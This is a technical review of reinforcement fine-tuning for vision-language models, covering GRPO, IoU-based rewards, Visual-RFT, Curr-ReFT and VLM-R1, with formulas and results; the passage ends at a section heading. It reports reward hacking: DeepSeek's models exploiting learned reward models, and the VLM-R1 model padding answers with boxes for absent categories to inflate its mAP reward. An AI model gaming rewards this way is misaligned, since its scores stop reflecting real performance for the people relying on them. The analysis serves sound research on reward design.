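# Reinforcement fine-tuning of vision-language models with checkable rewards: visual grounding, image-to-text reasoning and the limits of generalisation

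## Learning from checkable rewards, and what changes when the input is an image

Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training for an AI model that already works reasonably well. The model answers the same question several times, a rule scores each answer, and a small adjustment to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A reward is verifiable if the score comes from a fixed rule and a known correct answer, with no second model acting as judge. Mathematics and programming suit this kind of reward because a computer can compare two numbers or run a program against a set of tests.

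In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used the method to train a language model to reason at length, and described the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Nature published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September. Other groups soon tried the recipe on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. As Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *VLM-R1*, there was good reason to expect it to carry over, because many visual tasks already come with exact answers. For example, if someone has drawn a box around the dog in an image, a rule can measure how closely the model's box matches it. It is harder to establish how far the resulting gains extend beyond the task, prompt and data that produced them, and the answer depends on some details of the models and the training.

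### Inside a vision-language model

Most current vision-language models join three neural networks. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the patches show. A projector, usually a small two-layer network, converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses. The language model then processes them together with the words of the question and writes the answer. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout for a family of Alibaba models that Shen and colleagues and many others used in their experiments. The projector in these models is called a "merger" because it also shortens the sequence of vectors. In the successor family, the merger combines each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A token is one item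 in the sequence a language model reads, normally a word or part of a word.

After that step, the patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes in its summary of the Qwen2.5-VL design. What the model writes about the picture therefore depends on what the encoder and projector passed along.

Developers can train all of these parts or freeze some of them. The Qwen team first trained only Qwen3-VL's merger, with the encoder and language model frozen, then trained everything together. The same choice arises later, in reinforcement fine-tuning. *Vision-G1* (2025) froze the vision encoder and tuned only the language model. Software from Shen and colleagues supports freezing the vision encoder, training all parameters, or using LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training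 a small set of added ones.

If the encoder is frozen, no reward can recover a small label that the encoder blurred away; the language model can only learn to make better use of the vectors it gets. If the encoder is not frozen, the training signal reaches it too. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) found that training an unfrozen encoder changes its representations. However, they used a different algorithm, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so their result only suggests that the DeepSeek recipe would do the same.

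### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a language model trained to predict ordinary text but not to follow instructions. It was prompted to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 complete responses, and rules scored each response in two ways.

The accuracy reward was based on the final answer. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and a program had to pass tests. The format reward gave points for placing the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight. It deliberately did not score the quality of the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so that the model was free to find any way of working that led to correct results.

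In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, the model learns to reproduce a finished answer token by token. DeepSeek objected to using SFT for reasoning because people have to write the solutions, and because those solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a model could learn from, so imitating them may hold the model back. Reinforcement learning needs only the final answer to each question. DeepSeek still used SFT for the full DeepSeek-R1, because its predecessor's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Training began with a cold start, a supervised stage on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning.

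The earlier DeepSeek paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares SFT and reinforcement learning by how each changes the log-probability of tokens. SFT raises the log-probability of every token in the supplied answer, with a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning changes the log-probabilities of tokens in the model's own answers, with weights that depend on the score and can be negative.

Training can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so if all 16 attempts at a question fail, there is no correct one to favour. When training Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team therefore sampled 16 responses to each image question in advance and discarded any question on which all of them were wrong. It also dropped questions that the model already got right more than 90 per cent of the time.

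The other alternative to a rule is a learned reward model, a second network that predicts how people would judge an answer. This was the standard approach for chatbots, and the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 was first used with such a network in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek dropped the network for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In long training runs, the model being trained found weaknesses in the reward model. DeepSeek kept learned reward models for open-ended requests, where no rule exists, but used them only for the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. Rules also cover fewer tasks than learned reward models do. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to check automatically.

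### From scores to updates

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its older relative, PPO, trains an extra network of about the same size as the model to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the others in its group. If a question q yields answers o₁ to o_G with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

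If four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, their mean is 0.5 and their deviations from it are −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3. The average squared deviation is 0.045, so the standard deviation is about 0.212. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing to the update.

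Advantages depend only on how the rewards compare within the group. Rewards of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08 would give the same advantages, so four very poor answers can change the model as much as four decent ones. The format reward also has no effect once every answer follows the format, because adding one point to all four scores raises the mean by one point and leaves the advantages unchanged.

The effect can be large when only some answers follow the format. Suppose the best of the four leaves out the tags, the others each earn one format point, and the rule can still read all the answers. The totals are 1.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.8, and the advantages are about −0.17, 0.87, 0.87 and −1.57. The best answer, which has the lowest total, now gets the strongest push downward. *Dr. Seg* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a general result for a simplified version of GRPO. When a reward is a sum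 of parts, each part influences the update in proportion to its spread across the answers, multiplied by its correlation with the direction of the update. A part that varies widely can therefore outweigh one that varies by a few hundredths, even if the designer cares more about the second. This matters more for images than for mathematics, because visual rewards often add up several measurements.

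Two further devices keep the model from lurching. GRPO tracks how much more likely an answer has become since the model wrote it:

ρᵢ = π_new(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Here π stands for the probability that the model assigns to the answer, before and after the update. The quantity that training maximises is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D

The clip function holds the ratio within a band around 1. With ε = 0.2, raising a good answer's probability by more than a fifth brings no further benefit, nor does lowering a bad answer's probability by more than a fifth. If a bad answer has become more likely, the minimum keeps the full, unclipped penalty. In the first reinforcement stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows an elevenfold rise and sets no effective lower limit. DeepSeek explained that a narrow band cuts off the learning signal for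 many tokens, although a wide one can make training unstable.

The last term, D, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart:

D = π_ref/π_new − log(π_ref/π_new) − 1

D is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so training could move the model far from its starting point.

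Much of the trouble with images arises because GRPO, in its original formulation, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even though it computes the ratio token by token. Training therefore reinforces or discourages a correct observation, a false one and the final number together.

### Boxes as answers

Visual grounding means finding the part of an image that a text describes, usually by giving a box or a point. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work used the term only for queries that describe exactly one entity, and proposes including questions and instructions as well.

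The narrow version is called referring expression comprehension. The model gets an image and a phrase such as "the man in the red hat on the left" and must return a single box. Open-vocabulary detection is broader. A conventional object detector can name only the categories on a list fixed before training, whereas Zhu and Chen (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Vocabulary Detection and Segmentation*, define an open-vocabulary detector by its ability to classify objects beyond that list. For a vision-language model, Shen and colleagues frame the task as a prompt containing object names, to which the model replies with a label and a box for every matching object, and there may be several or none.

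Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For example, the boxes [0, 0, 10, 10] and [5, 0, 15, 10], written as left, top, right and bottom coordinates, each have an area of 100 and share a strip 5 wide and 10 high. The intersection is 50, the union is 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, and the IoU is only 1/3, even though each box covers half of the other. Tests of referring expression comprehension usually count the share of predicted boxes whose IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. For boxes like these, a sideways shift of one third of the width lowers the IoU to 0.5.

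*Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made IoU itself part of the reward. IoU suits GRPO because it can rank answers that are all imperfect. If the four rewards in the earlier example are IoU values, a right-or-wrong reward with a threshold of 0.5 turns them into 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the best box is rewarded no more than the two middling ones. Sun and colleagues report that most work on visual perception had still adopted right-or-wrong rewards from mathematics, and they call the loss of information unnecessary.

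When an image contains several objects, one IoU value is not enough. The standard score for detection is mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision for each object category. To compute average precision for one category, such as dogs, we sort the predicted boxes by the model's confidence and go down the list. A box is correct if its IoU with a dog not already matched to an earlier box reaches the threshold. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all the dogs found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall. Suppose an image contains two dogs and the model returns three boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 when the model has found one dog and 2/3 when it has found both, so the average precision is about 0.83.

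mAP is the mean of this figure over all categories, with rare categories counting as much as common ones, and often over several thresholds too. The scoring code for COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, uses ten IoU thresholds by default, from 0.5 to 0.95; a copy is available on Hugging Face. Open-vocabulary tests on COCO commonly use 0.5 alone. They also split the categories, as *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (2023) describes, into 48 base classes that appear in the training data and 17 novel ones that do not, and the score on the novel classes is the one of most interest.

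### Misreading, misreasoning and built-in assumptions

A text-only mathematics problem gives the model the facts in writing, but in a visual problem the model first has to read them from the image, and it can make mistakes in doing so. For example, the model might be shown a triangle with angles of 50° and 60° marked and asked for the third angle. In one answer it misreads the 50 as 30 and correctly works out 90°. In another it reads both labels correctly but makes a mistake in the subtraction and gets 60°. Both answers get a reward of 0. GRPO then lowers the probability of every token in both by the same weight, including the correct subtraction in the first and the correct reading in the second. If the model ignores the diagram and happens to guess 70°, it gets the full reward, and training reinforces the guess.

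Over many samples some of this averages out, since accurate reading leads to a correct answer more often than misreading does. But the signal is indirect, and it disappears where the model can score well without using the image. One remedy is to score each step of the reasoning separately. *DeepSeekMath* explored this for text, using a second learned model to score each step. This gives up the fixed rule that made the reward hard to fool.

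Another remedy is to select the data carefully. When preparing reasoning examples for Qwen3-VL's cold start, the Qwen team discarded every visual mathematics problem that one of its text models could solve without the image. The need for this filter suggests that such problems are common. A more direct check is blind training, a control that blanks out the training images and leaves everything else the same. The SeePhys Pro experiments did this for reinforcement learning by blacking out the images.

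The other difficulty is that visual tasks often need their own rewards, data and prompts. A task-specific prior is an assumption about one task that is built into its prompt, data or reward. The text recipe has such assumptions too, for instance that every question has one short final answer, but this one covers much of mathematics and science. Visual tasks need answers in different forms, such as one box, a list of labelled boxes, a count or the name of a species. Sun and colleagues observe that most visual projects create a special dataset and a special reward for each target task. Even the Qwen team, which trained on many tasks at once under one reward framework, wrote the core reward logic separately for each task and used task-specific prompts to get the right output format.

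Designers can settle much of a task in advance through the prompt. In *Visual-RFT*, the prompt for one classification task states that the image contains a plant and asks for the species. The detection prompt names the category to look for, sets the coordinate range and supplies the wording to use when nothing matches. Shen and colleagues' prompt for referring expressions asks for the box of the region that a sentence describes, and the reward compares the model's box with a single correct box. This training never includes a sentence that fits nothing in the picture, or one that fits two things equally well. These limits are acceptable if people only want the model to do that task, but they become a problem when people take a higher score as evidence that the model sees or reasons better in general.

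RefCOCO is a standard dataset for referring expressions, but according to *FORUM* (2026) a model can often answer its questions from the category name alone. If the image contains only one dog, the model can ignore the rest of the phrase. *FORUM* instead uses the Ref-Adv benchmark, where every image contains at least two distractors of the same category as the target, four on average, and about a fifth of the phrases contain a negation. Reinforcement learning on the easier questions can raise the score simply by making the model better at finding the only object of the named category.

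Researchers try to catch this with an out-of-domain test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data. Such a test checks assumptions in the data but often leaves others untested. If the new dataset also asks for one box per phrase, with the same prompt, a model can do well on it and still be unable to reply that the object is not there.

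## Visual-RFT: rewarding boxes by their overlap with the correct ones

Liu and colleagues released Visual-RFT in March 2025, weeks after DeepSeek-R1, and presented it at the computer vision conference ICCV later that year. They claimed that reinforcement fine-tuning on a few dozen to a few thousand labelled images is enough to improve a small vision-language model at detecting, locating and classifying objects, and that it works much better than SFT on the same images. Their experiments support much of this, but the evidence is much weaker for their claim that the method works because the model comes to understand the task.

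### From prompt to score

Visual-RFT starts from two versions of Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (2B and 7B below). The detection prompt asks for a box around every object of one named category and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each box. The model puts its reasoning and its answer in tags, as DeepSeek-R1 does. In Liu and colleagues' published training script, the model samples eight responses to each prompt. They advise that 200 training steps should be enough for a dataset of a few hundred images.

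A rule then scores each response. It sorts the predicted boxes by confidence, highest first, pairs them with the true boxes and computes the IoU of each pair. If the IoU falls below a threshold, the rule sets it to 0. An unmatched box also gets 0. The threshold is 0.5 in Visual-RFT++, a November 2026 extension. In it, Liu and colleagues also train models to search the web and to edit images by writing code.

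The reward for detection has three parts:

R = R_IoU + R_conf + R_format

R_IoU = (IoU₁ + … + IoUₙ) / n

R_conf = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n, where rᵢ = cᵢ if box i has a match and 1 − cᵢ if it has none

Here n is the number of boxes in the model's answer and cᵢ is the model's confidence in box i. The confidence part rewards high confidence in boxes that match and low confidence in those that don't. R_format is the usual format reward. For classification, the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, plus the format reward.

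Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the model returns three boxes. The first has an IoU of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.95, and the second has an IoU of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.8. The third has an IoU of 0.3, which the rule sets to 0, and a confidence of 0.4. The IoU part is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.53 and the confidence part is (0.95 + 0.8 + (1 − 0.4))/3 ≈ 0.78. With one point for format, the total is about 2.32. Leaving out the false box raises the total to 2.68, as it should.

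### What the formula favours

If the model also leaves out the second dog, the total rises again, to 2.85. The formula divides by the number of boxes the model returned, not the number of objects in the picture, so missing an object carries no penalty. An extra box helps only if its score is above the average of the other boxes. If the picture has five dogs, one box with an IoU of 0.9 scores higher than five boxes with an IoU of 0.8 at equal confidence, although it finds only one dog. Average precision at a threshold of 0.5 would instead give the single box 0.2 and the five boxes 1.

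This is an interpretation of the formula, and Liu and colleagues did not observe it. They tested with mAP, which penalises missed objects, and the scores rose. Perhaps the training was too short for the model to learn to leave objects out, or perhaps the choice rarely arose. Shen and colleagues later tried the obvious fix of using mAP itself as the reward.

The confidence part of the reward favours extreme values. If a box has a probability p of matching, its expected reward for a stated confidence c is p·c + (1 − p)(1 − c). For p = 0.7, an accurate confidence of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while a confidence of 1 earns 0.7. The best policy is therefore to answer 1 whenever a match is more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. The sample outputs in *Supplementary Material for Visual-RFT* fit this pattern: nearly every box has a confidence of 0.99 or 1.0, and the exceptions are two boxes around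 cups, both with a confidence of 0.0. Since mAP ranks boxes by confidence, a model that gives them all 0.99 loses some of the benefit of ranking.

All three parts of the reward seem to contribute. When Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight COCO categories, the model trained with equal weights scored an mAP of 47.4. Halving the weight of the IoU part lowered this to 44.0, halving the confidence part to 45.0 and halving the format part to 45.7. These drops are modest, and in each case the model kept most of its gain over the untrained model, which scored 19.6.

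### Results on two sizes of model

Liu and colleagues ran four kinds of experiment, each time comparing the untrained model, the model after SFT and the model after reinforcement fine-tuning.

The classification experiments used four datasets of similar-looking things: 102 kinds of flower, 37 breeds of cat and dog, about 100 aircraft models and 196 kinds of car. With one training image per category, reinforcement fine-tuning raised the 2B model's average accuracy from 56.0 to 80.3 per cent, while SFT lowered it to 51.7. With 16 images per category, reinforcement fine-tuning reached 85.3 per cent and SFT reached 64.0.

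The few-shot detection experiments used eight COCO categories, including bus, cat and toilet. Visual-RFT raised the 2B model's mAP from 19.6 to 33.6 with one image per category and to 47.4 with eight, while SFT reached 19.5 and 30.2 with the same numbers of images. Using sixteen images gave no further gain, with an mAP of 46.8. A similar experiment used six rare categories from LVIS, a dataset with over 1,200 categories, many of which appear in only a handful of images.

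For reasoning grounding, Liu and colleagues used LISA, a dataset whose questions describe an object indirectly. One question asks what people put on a table to make a room brighter, and the answer is a box around the lamp. Both methods trained on 239 images for 500 steps. Passing the 2B model's boxes to SAM, a separate model that outlines objects, also gave better outlines than before, raising the overlap score from 25.3 to 34.4.

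The last experiment tested the model on categories missing from its fine-tuning data. It was trained on 6,000 annotations covering 65 COCO categories, then tested on the other 15 COCO categories and 13 rare ones from LVIS. The table gives results for both model sizes, using accuracy for classification, mean IoU as a percentage for LISA, and mAP for the rest.

| Test | 2B untrained | 2B, SFT | 2B, Visual-RFT | 7B untrained | 7B, SFT | 7B, Visual-RFT |
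|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 4 images per category | 56.0 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 57.4 | 67.3 | 85.6 |
| 8 COCO categories, 4 images each | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| 6 rare LVIS categories, up to 10 images each | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 27.6 | 33.8 |
| LISA | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |
| 15 new COCO categories | 9.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 35.8 |
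| 13 new rare LVIS categories | 2.7 | 7.6 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 30.4 |

For the conference version, Liu and colleagues repeated the COCO test with the more usual split of 48 base and 17 new categories and only ten training images per base category. On the new categories, the 2B model's score rose from 9.6 to 27.9, compared with 16.7 after SFT, and the 7B model's rose from 25.0 to 32.3, compared with 26.9 after SFT. These gains are slightly smaller than in the earlier test, but the pattern is the same. On the rare LVIS categories, the trained 7B model beat the specialist detector Grounding DINO, which scored 23.9, and the 2B model came close to it.

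### Does the model understand the task?

Liu and colleagues attributed Visual-RFT's advantage over SFT to "true deep understanding of the task, rather than merely memorizing the data". In the same passages of Visual-RFT++, they replaced this wording with a claim of strong generalisation, which is easier to defend.

The new categories are the best evidence for the stronger claim, but they are new only to the fine-tuning. They include cats, trains and aeroplanes, which a model pretrained on large numbers of captioned images has surely seen. The untrained 2B model scored higher on the new categories (9.8) than on the 65 training categories (6.0), and training roughly tripled both scores, to 31.3 and 20.6. This looks like a general improvement in answering detection prompts, which the model could apply to any object it already recognised. That skill is useful, and SFT did not teach it nearly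 as well, but it is not evidence that the model learned new visual concepts.

In the supplement, training on one image for each of the 65 categories raised the score on new categories to 25.1, and training on four images each raised it to 32.0, slightly higher than with the 6,000 annotations. This is further evidence that the model is probably learning how to use what it already knows, since it needed so few examples.

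The classification results fit this explanation too. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so with one photograph per category it has little chance of teaching car names the model doesn't already know. Yet accuracy on cars rose from 56.8 to 93.8 per cent after training on one photograph per category. The untrained 7B model did hardly better on average than the untrained 2B model (57.4 against 56.0), which suggests that something other than visual ability or knowledge was holding both back. One possible cause is how the models named their answers. The car labels consist of make, model and year, but the sample answers in the supplement stop at names like "Toyota 4Runner". An accuracy of 93.8 per cent seems to require that the scoring accepted such answers, in which case a model could do well by giving less detail.

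On chest X-rays, by contrast, the 2B model started with almost no relevant knowledge. Asked to classify images as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19, the untrained model called nearly everything normal and averaged 32.3 per cent, about what guessing would give. Visual-RFT with one image per class left the average at 33.2 per cent. With eight images per class it reached 53.9 per cent, against 36.8 for SFT, but the model still recognised only 28.5 per cent of the pneumonia cases.

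#### The larger model

If reinforcement fine-tuning mostly helps a model use abilities it already has, a stronger model should gain less from it. The 7B model did gain less than the 2B model in four of the six tests in the table. The gain fell from 10.7 points to 3.5 on LISA and from 21.5 to 9.5 on new COCO categories. The 7B model gained slightly more on classification and the six rare LVIS categories. However, the lead over SFT was smaller for the 7B model in all six tests, falling from 13.1 points to 6.4 on the 13 new LVIS categories. On three of the six rare LVIS categories (horse buggy, omelet and papaya), the 7B model scored higher after SFT than after reinforcement fine-tuning.

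#### The SFT baseline

Some of the SFT results are strangely poor. On cars, SFT lowered the 2B model's score from 56.8 per cent to 30.0 with one image per category and to 41.5 with sixteen. On the new COCO categories, SFT reached 19.4 with four images per base category but only 13.6 with 6,000 annotations. More correct examples should not normally make a model worse, so better settings might have given a stronger baseline. In the examples from Liu and colleagues, the SFT model also gives a bare label while the Visual-RFT model reasons first, so the comparison changes both the training method and the form of the answer.

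A month later, *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provided an outside comparison, training the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL for 300 steps with each method. On about 6,000 aircraft images, SFT reached 75.9 per cent and reinforcement fine-tuning 83.3. This 7.5-point lead is much smaller than the 28.6 points that Liu and colleagues found on average in the one-shot test, but close to their 7.2-point lead on aircraft in that test. Their large average came mainly from cars and pets, where SFT made the model worse. Reinforcement fine-tuning did better than SFT in both studies, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the dataset.

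Liu and colleagues trained the 2B model on two images per kind of flower and then tested it on pets. SFT lowered its accuracy on pets to well below that of the model before fine-tuning, while reinforcement fine-tuning preserved its ability to tell the breeds apart. When a model learns from its own answers, this seems to disturb its other abilities less than copying someone else's, which is a good reason to prefer reinforcement fine-tuning even where it improves the target task only slightly.

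#### The same form of answer every time

In all of the transfer tests, the model answers in the form it practised. A model trained to draw boxes for flagged categories gets a new category name in the same prompt, and one trained to name flowers has to name a breed. None of the tests requires the detection model to count the dogs, say which is nearer or explain why a box is wrong, though one might expect a model that understood what a dog in a picture is to do these things.

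Chen and colleagues show that the form of the prompt can matter a lot. On their aircraft task, the reinforced model scored 83.3 per cent when the prompt asked for reasoning in tags, as in training, but 63.6 when it asked for the answer directly. The SFT model scored 75.9 per cent or just under with either prompt, so it was 12 points ahead on direct answers. On their two other tasks, judging the tone of banners and answering spatial questions, changing the prompt made little difference to the reinforced model.

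The written reasoning also doesn't seem to explain most of the gain. In the supplement, the method scored 35.9 on LISA without the reasoning and 37.6 with it. On COCO detection, it did slightly better without the reasoning, at 44.3 against 42.6. Reasoning may add little to detection because it can simply restate what is in the image. In one example, the model writes only that the image shows two cats before boxing them.

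### Curr-ReFT: a coarser reward and easier questions first

In the same month, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Curr-ReFT in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models with Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They had found that small models improved quickly on simple tasks, then hit what they call a brick wall. On harder examples the training curve fluctuated, and the model got worse at tasks it could already do.

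Their remedy is to make the question format harder in three stages. First the model answers yes-or-no questions, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Then it answers multiple-choice questions. When several options are correct, selecting exactly those options earns 1, and selecting only some of them, with no wrong ones, earns 0.2. Finally it answers freely, with a box, a label or the solution to a mathematics problem.

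The box reward in that last stage averages the IoU of the boxes that match well enough, then gives 1 if the average is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Because the average leaves out boxes without a match, one good box and nine wrong ones would still get 1, whereas Visual-RFT's average would drop sharply. This again is a reading of the formula, and it matters little if each phrase has one target and the model returns one box. Deng and colleagues also use 0.5 as the threshold for a correct box in their tests, so the reward trains the model for exactly what the tests measure, and neither gives a higher score for a tighter box above that threshold.

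Most of the experiments used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. For detection, the model was trained on 3,000 RefCOCO images and tested out of domain on RefGTA, a set of video game scenes. After SFT it placed 75.2 per cent of boxes correctly on RefCOCO and 52.3 per cent on RefGTA. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning raised these figures to 88.3 and 64.2 per cent, and adding the staged questions raised them to 90.6 and 67.1 per cent. Most of the improvement over SFT came from reinforcement, and the staged questions added two or three points.

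Curr-ReFT ends with a round of SFT on 1,520 answers that GPT-4o had scored above 85 out of 100. This step drops the fixed rule to protect the model's general abilities. Detection scores fell slightly, to 89.8 and 65.6, while scores on several broad benchmarks rose.

The figures for the untrained model are less dependable. Deng and colleagues give its RefCOCO accuracy as 61.8 per cent in one table and 31.8 in others, so training could have added about 28 points or about 58. For out-of-domain mathematics they give either 40.8 or 17.8. SFT scored 30.8 on that test, so it made the model generalise either worse or better, depending on which baseline is right. The comparison between the trained models does not depend on the baseline. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning scored 74.1 on the same test, and 78.4 with the stages added.

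## VLM-R1: transfer to harder questions, and a detection reward the model exploited

The Visual-RFT detection reward did not account for objects the model missed. Shen and colleagues tried mAP, the usual test score, as the reward instead, and their model earned more reward but detected objects less well. Their project, VLM-R1, also tests whether reinforcement learning on easy questions prepares a model for harder ones. They released the software in February 2025 and a technical report in April.

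### Two tasks and their rewards

The two tasks are referring expression comprehension, with one box per phrase, and open-vocabulary detection, with any number of boxes. Shen and colleagues chose them because their answers look alike but the tasks differ in difficulty, and because specialist detectors still beat vision-language models at both. On RefCOCO, the 341-million-parameter Grounding DINO scored 90.6 per cent and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.1. On ODinW, a detection benchmark, Grounding DINO scored 55.0 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.5.

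For phrases, the accuracy reward is simply the IoU between the model's box and the correct one. For detection it is

R = min(1, N_true / N_pred) × mAP

Here N_true is the number of true boxes in the image and N_pred is the number the model returned. Shen and colleagues call the first factor, a length penalty, odLength. They also add the usual format reward in both tasks.

Most experiments use the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL and sample eight answers to each prompt. Shen and colleagues give the penalty for drifting from the original model a weight of 0.04 for phrase grounding and 0 for detection, which removes the penalty.

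### From plain descriptions to indirect questions

For the transfer test, they trained the model on RefCOCO and two sister datasets, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, whose phrases mostly describe an object's appearance or position. They then tested it on LISA-Grounding, where the model must answer LISA's indirect questions by drawing boxes. In one example, it has to work out which player is the goalkeeper before it can draw the box. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

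| Test set | Untrained | SFT, 600 steps | Reinforcement learning, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| RefCOCO+ | 82.0 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.5 | 54.8 | 63.1 |

On phrases like those in the training data, SFT barely changed the score and reinforcement learning raised it by one to two points. On LISA-Grounding, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6.6 points and SFT lowered it by 1.7. Shen and colleagues conclude that the model learned patterns of reasoning from data that didn't require reasoning, and that these patterns transferred to harder questions.

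The timing of the gains doesn't fit this account very well. After 100 steps the LISA score had reached 61.8, four-fifths of its eventual gain, while the scores on the three familiar test sets had hardly moved. Most of their improvement came after step 300. If the model had been learning a skill on easy phrases and then applying it to hard ones, we would expect the easy phrases to improve first, or at least at the same time. The early steps may instead have changed how the model answers, perhaps by making it write something useful before it gives a box. Users would still benefit, but training on RefCOCO would not have taught the model to reason.

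Om AI Lab (2025), the group behind the project, says on the model's download page that its earlier SFT experiments on this task used mismatched image-size settings. It reran the study with the correct settings and a harder out-of-domain test, and the LISA figures appear to come from the new runs.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, repeated the transfer from RefCOCO to LISA and found a much smaller advantage for reinforcement learning. They trained the same 3B model on 10,000 RefCOCO examples. It scored 65.9 on LISA after reinforcement learning and 63.9 after SFT, a lead of 2.0 points compared with the 8.3 Shen and colleagues found. For the 7B model the lead was 1.7 points. Their starting model, after one short round of SFT on 400 examples, already scored 64.8, more than Shen and colleagues' model reached after reinforcement learning. Differences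 in image size or prompts could account for some of this. Both groups found that reinforcement learning did better than SFT, but the size of its advantage depends a good deal on the setup.

Lu and colleagues also offer an explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage that doesn't involve reasoning. They had the model answer each training question eight times and called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. GRPO only compares answers to the same question, so it skips the hard questions, while SFT makes the model imitate the answers to all of them. SFT on hard examples alone lowered the 3B model's LISA score by 3.5 points. Removing the hard examples from ordinary SFT raised the score from 63.9 to 64.9, about halfway to the reinforcement learning result. This filtered SFT averaged 59.4 on four out-of-domain tests, two of classification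 and two of grounding, compared with 58.3 for reinforcement learning.

This explanation works best for right-or-wrong rewards. VLM-R1 rewards the IoU itself, so eight bad boxes with different IoU values between 0.1 and 0.4 still earn different rewards, and GRPO can learn from a hard question too. Data filtering may explain part of the gap on LISA, but probably not for the reason Lu and colleagues give, at least when the reward is graded.

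### How the model exploited mAP

When Shen and colleagues used mAP alone as the detection reward, the model exploited how the official COCO scoring code handles categories missing from an image.

Each training prompt listed every description that matched something in the image, plus one to three descriptions taken from other images. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the prompt asks for dogs, cats, horses and bicycles. Average precision is undefined for a category with no true objects. The copy of the code on Hugging Face records it as −1, and the code leaves such entries out of the mean, so only the dogs count. If the model draws two good boxes around the dogs and six more around imaginary cats, horses and bicycles, its mAP is still 1.

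When a model is unsure whether there is a cat in the picture, drawing a box for one therefore raises the score if the cat is there and changes nothing if it isn't. Over many prompts, GRPO favours answers that name more things. Extra boxes within a category also carry little penalty. All boxes have a confidence of 1, so they stay in the order the model listed them, and wrong boxes listed after the last correct one don't affect average precision. Shen and colleagues show an answer full of boxes with identical coordinates, some right and some wrong, that still earned a fairly high reward. Answers grew much longer during training, above all in runs without the drift penalty.

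The same habit lowers the model's score in the final test. The prompt lists all 80 COCO categories for every image, and the code scores the whole dataset together. Almost every category then has true objects somewhere, so an imaginary cat counts as a false detection of a cat. Its confidence is 1, the same as for real cats, so the scorer cannot rank it below them. After training on plain mAP, the model scored 11.8 on COCO, below the untrained model's 14.2. Its precision fell from 56.1 to 46.0 per cent, and the extra boxes did not find more objects, since recall stayed at about 33 per cent.

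This is an unusually clear case of reward hacking, because the reward and the test use the same measure and the same code. The only difference is that the reward is computed on a single image and the test score on thousands.

#### What the length penalty does

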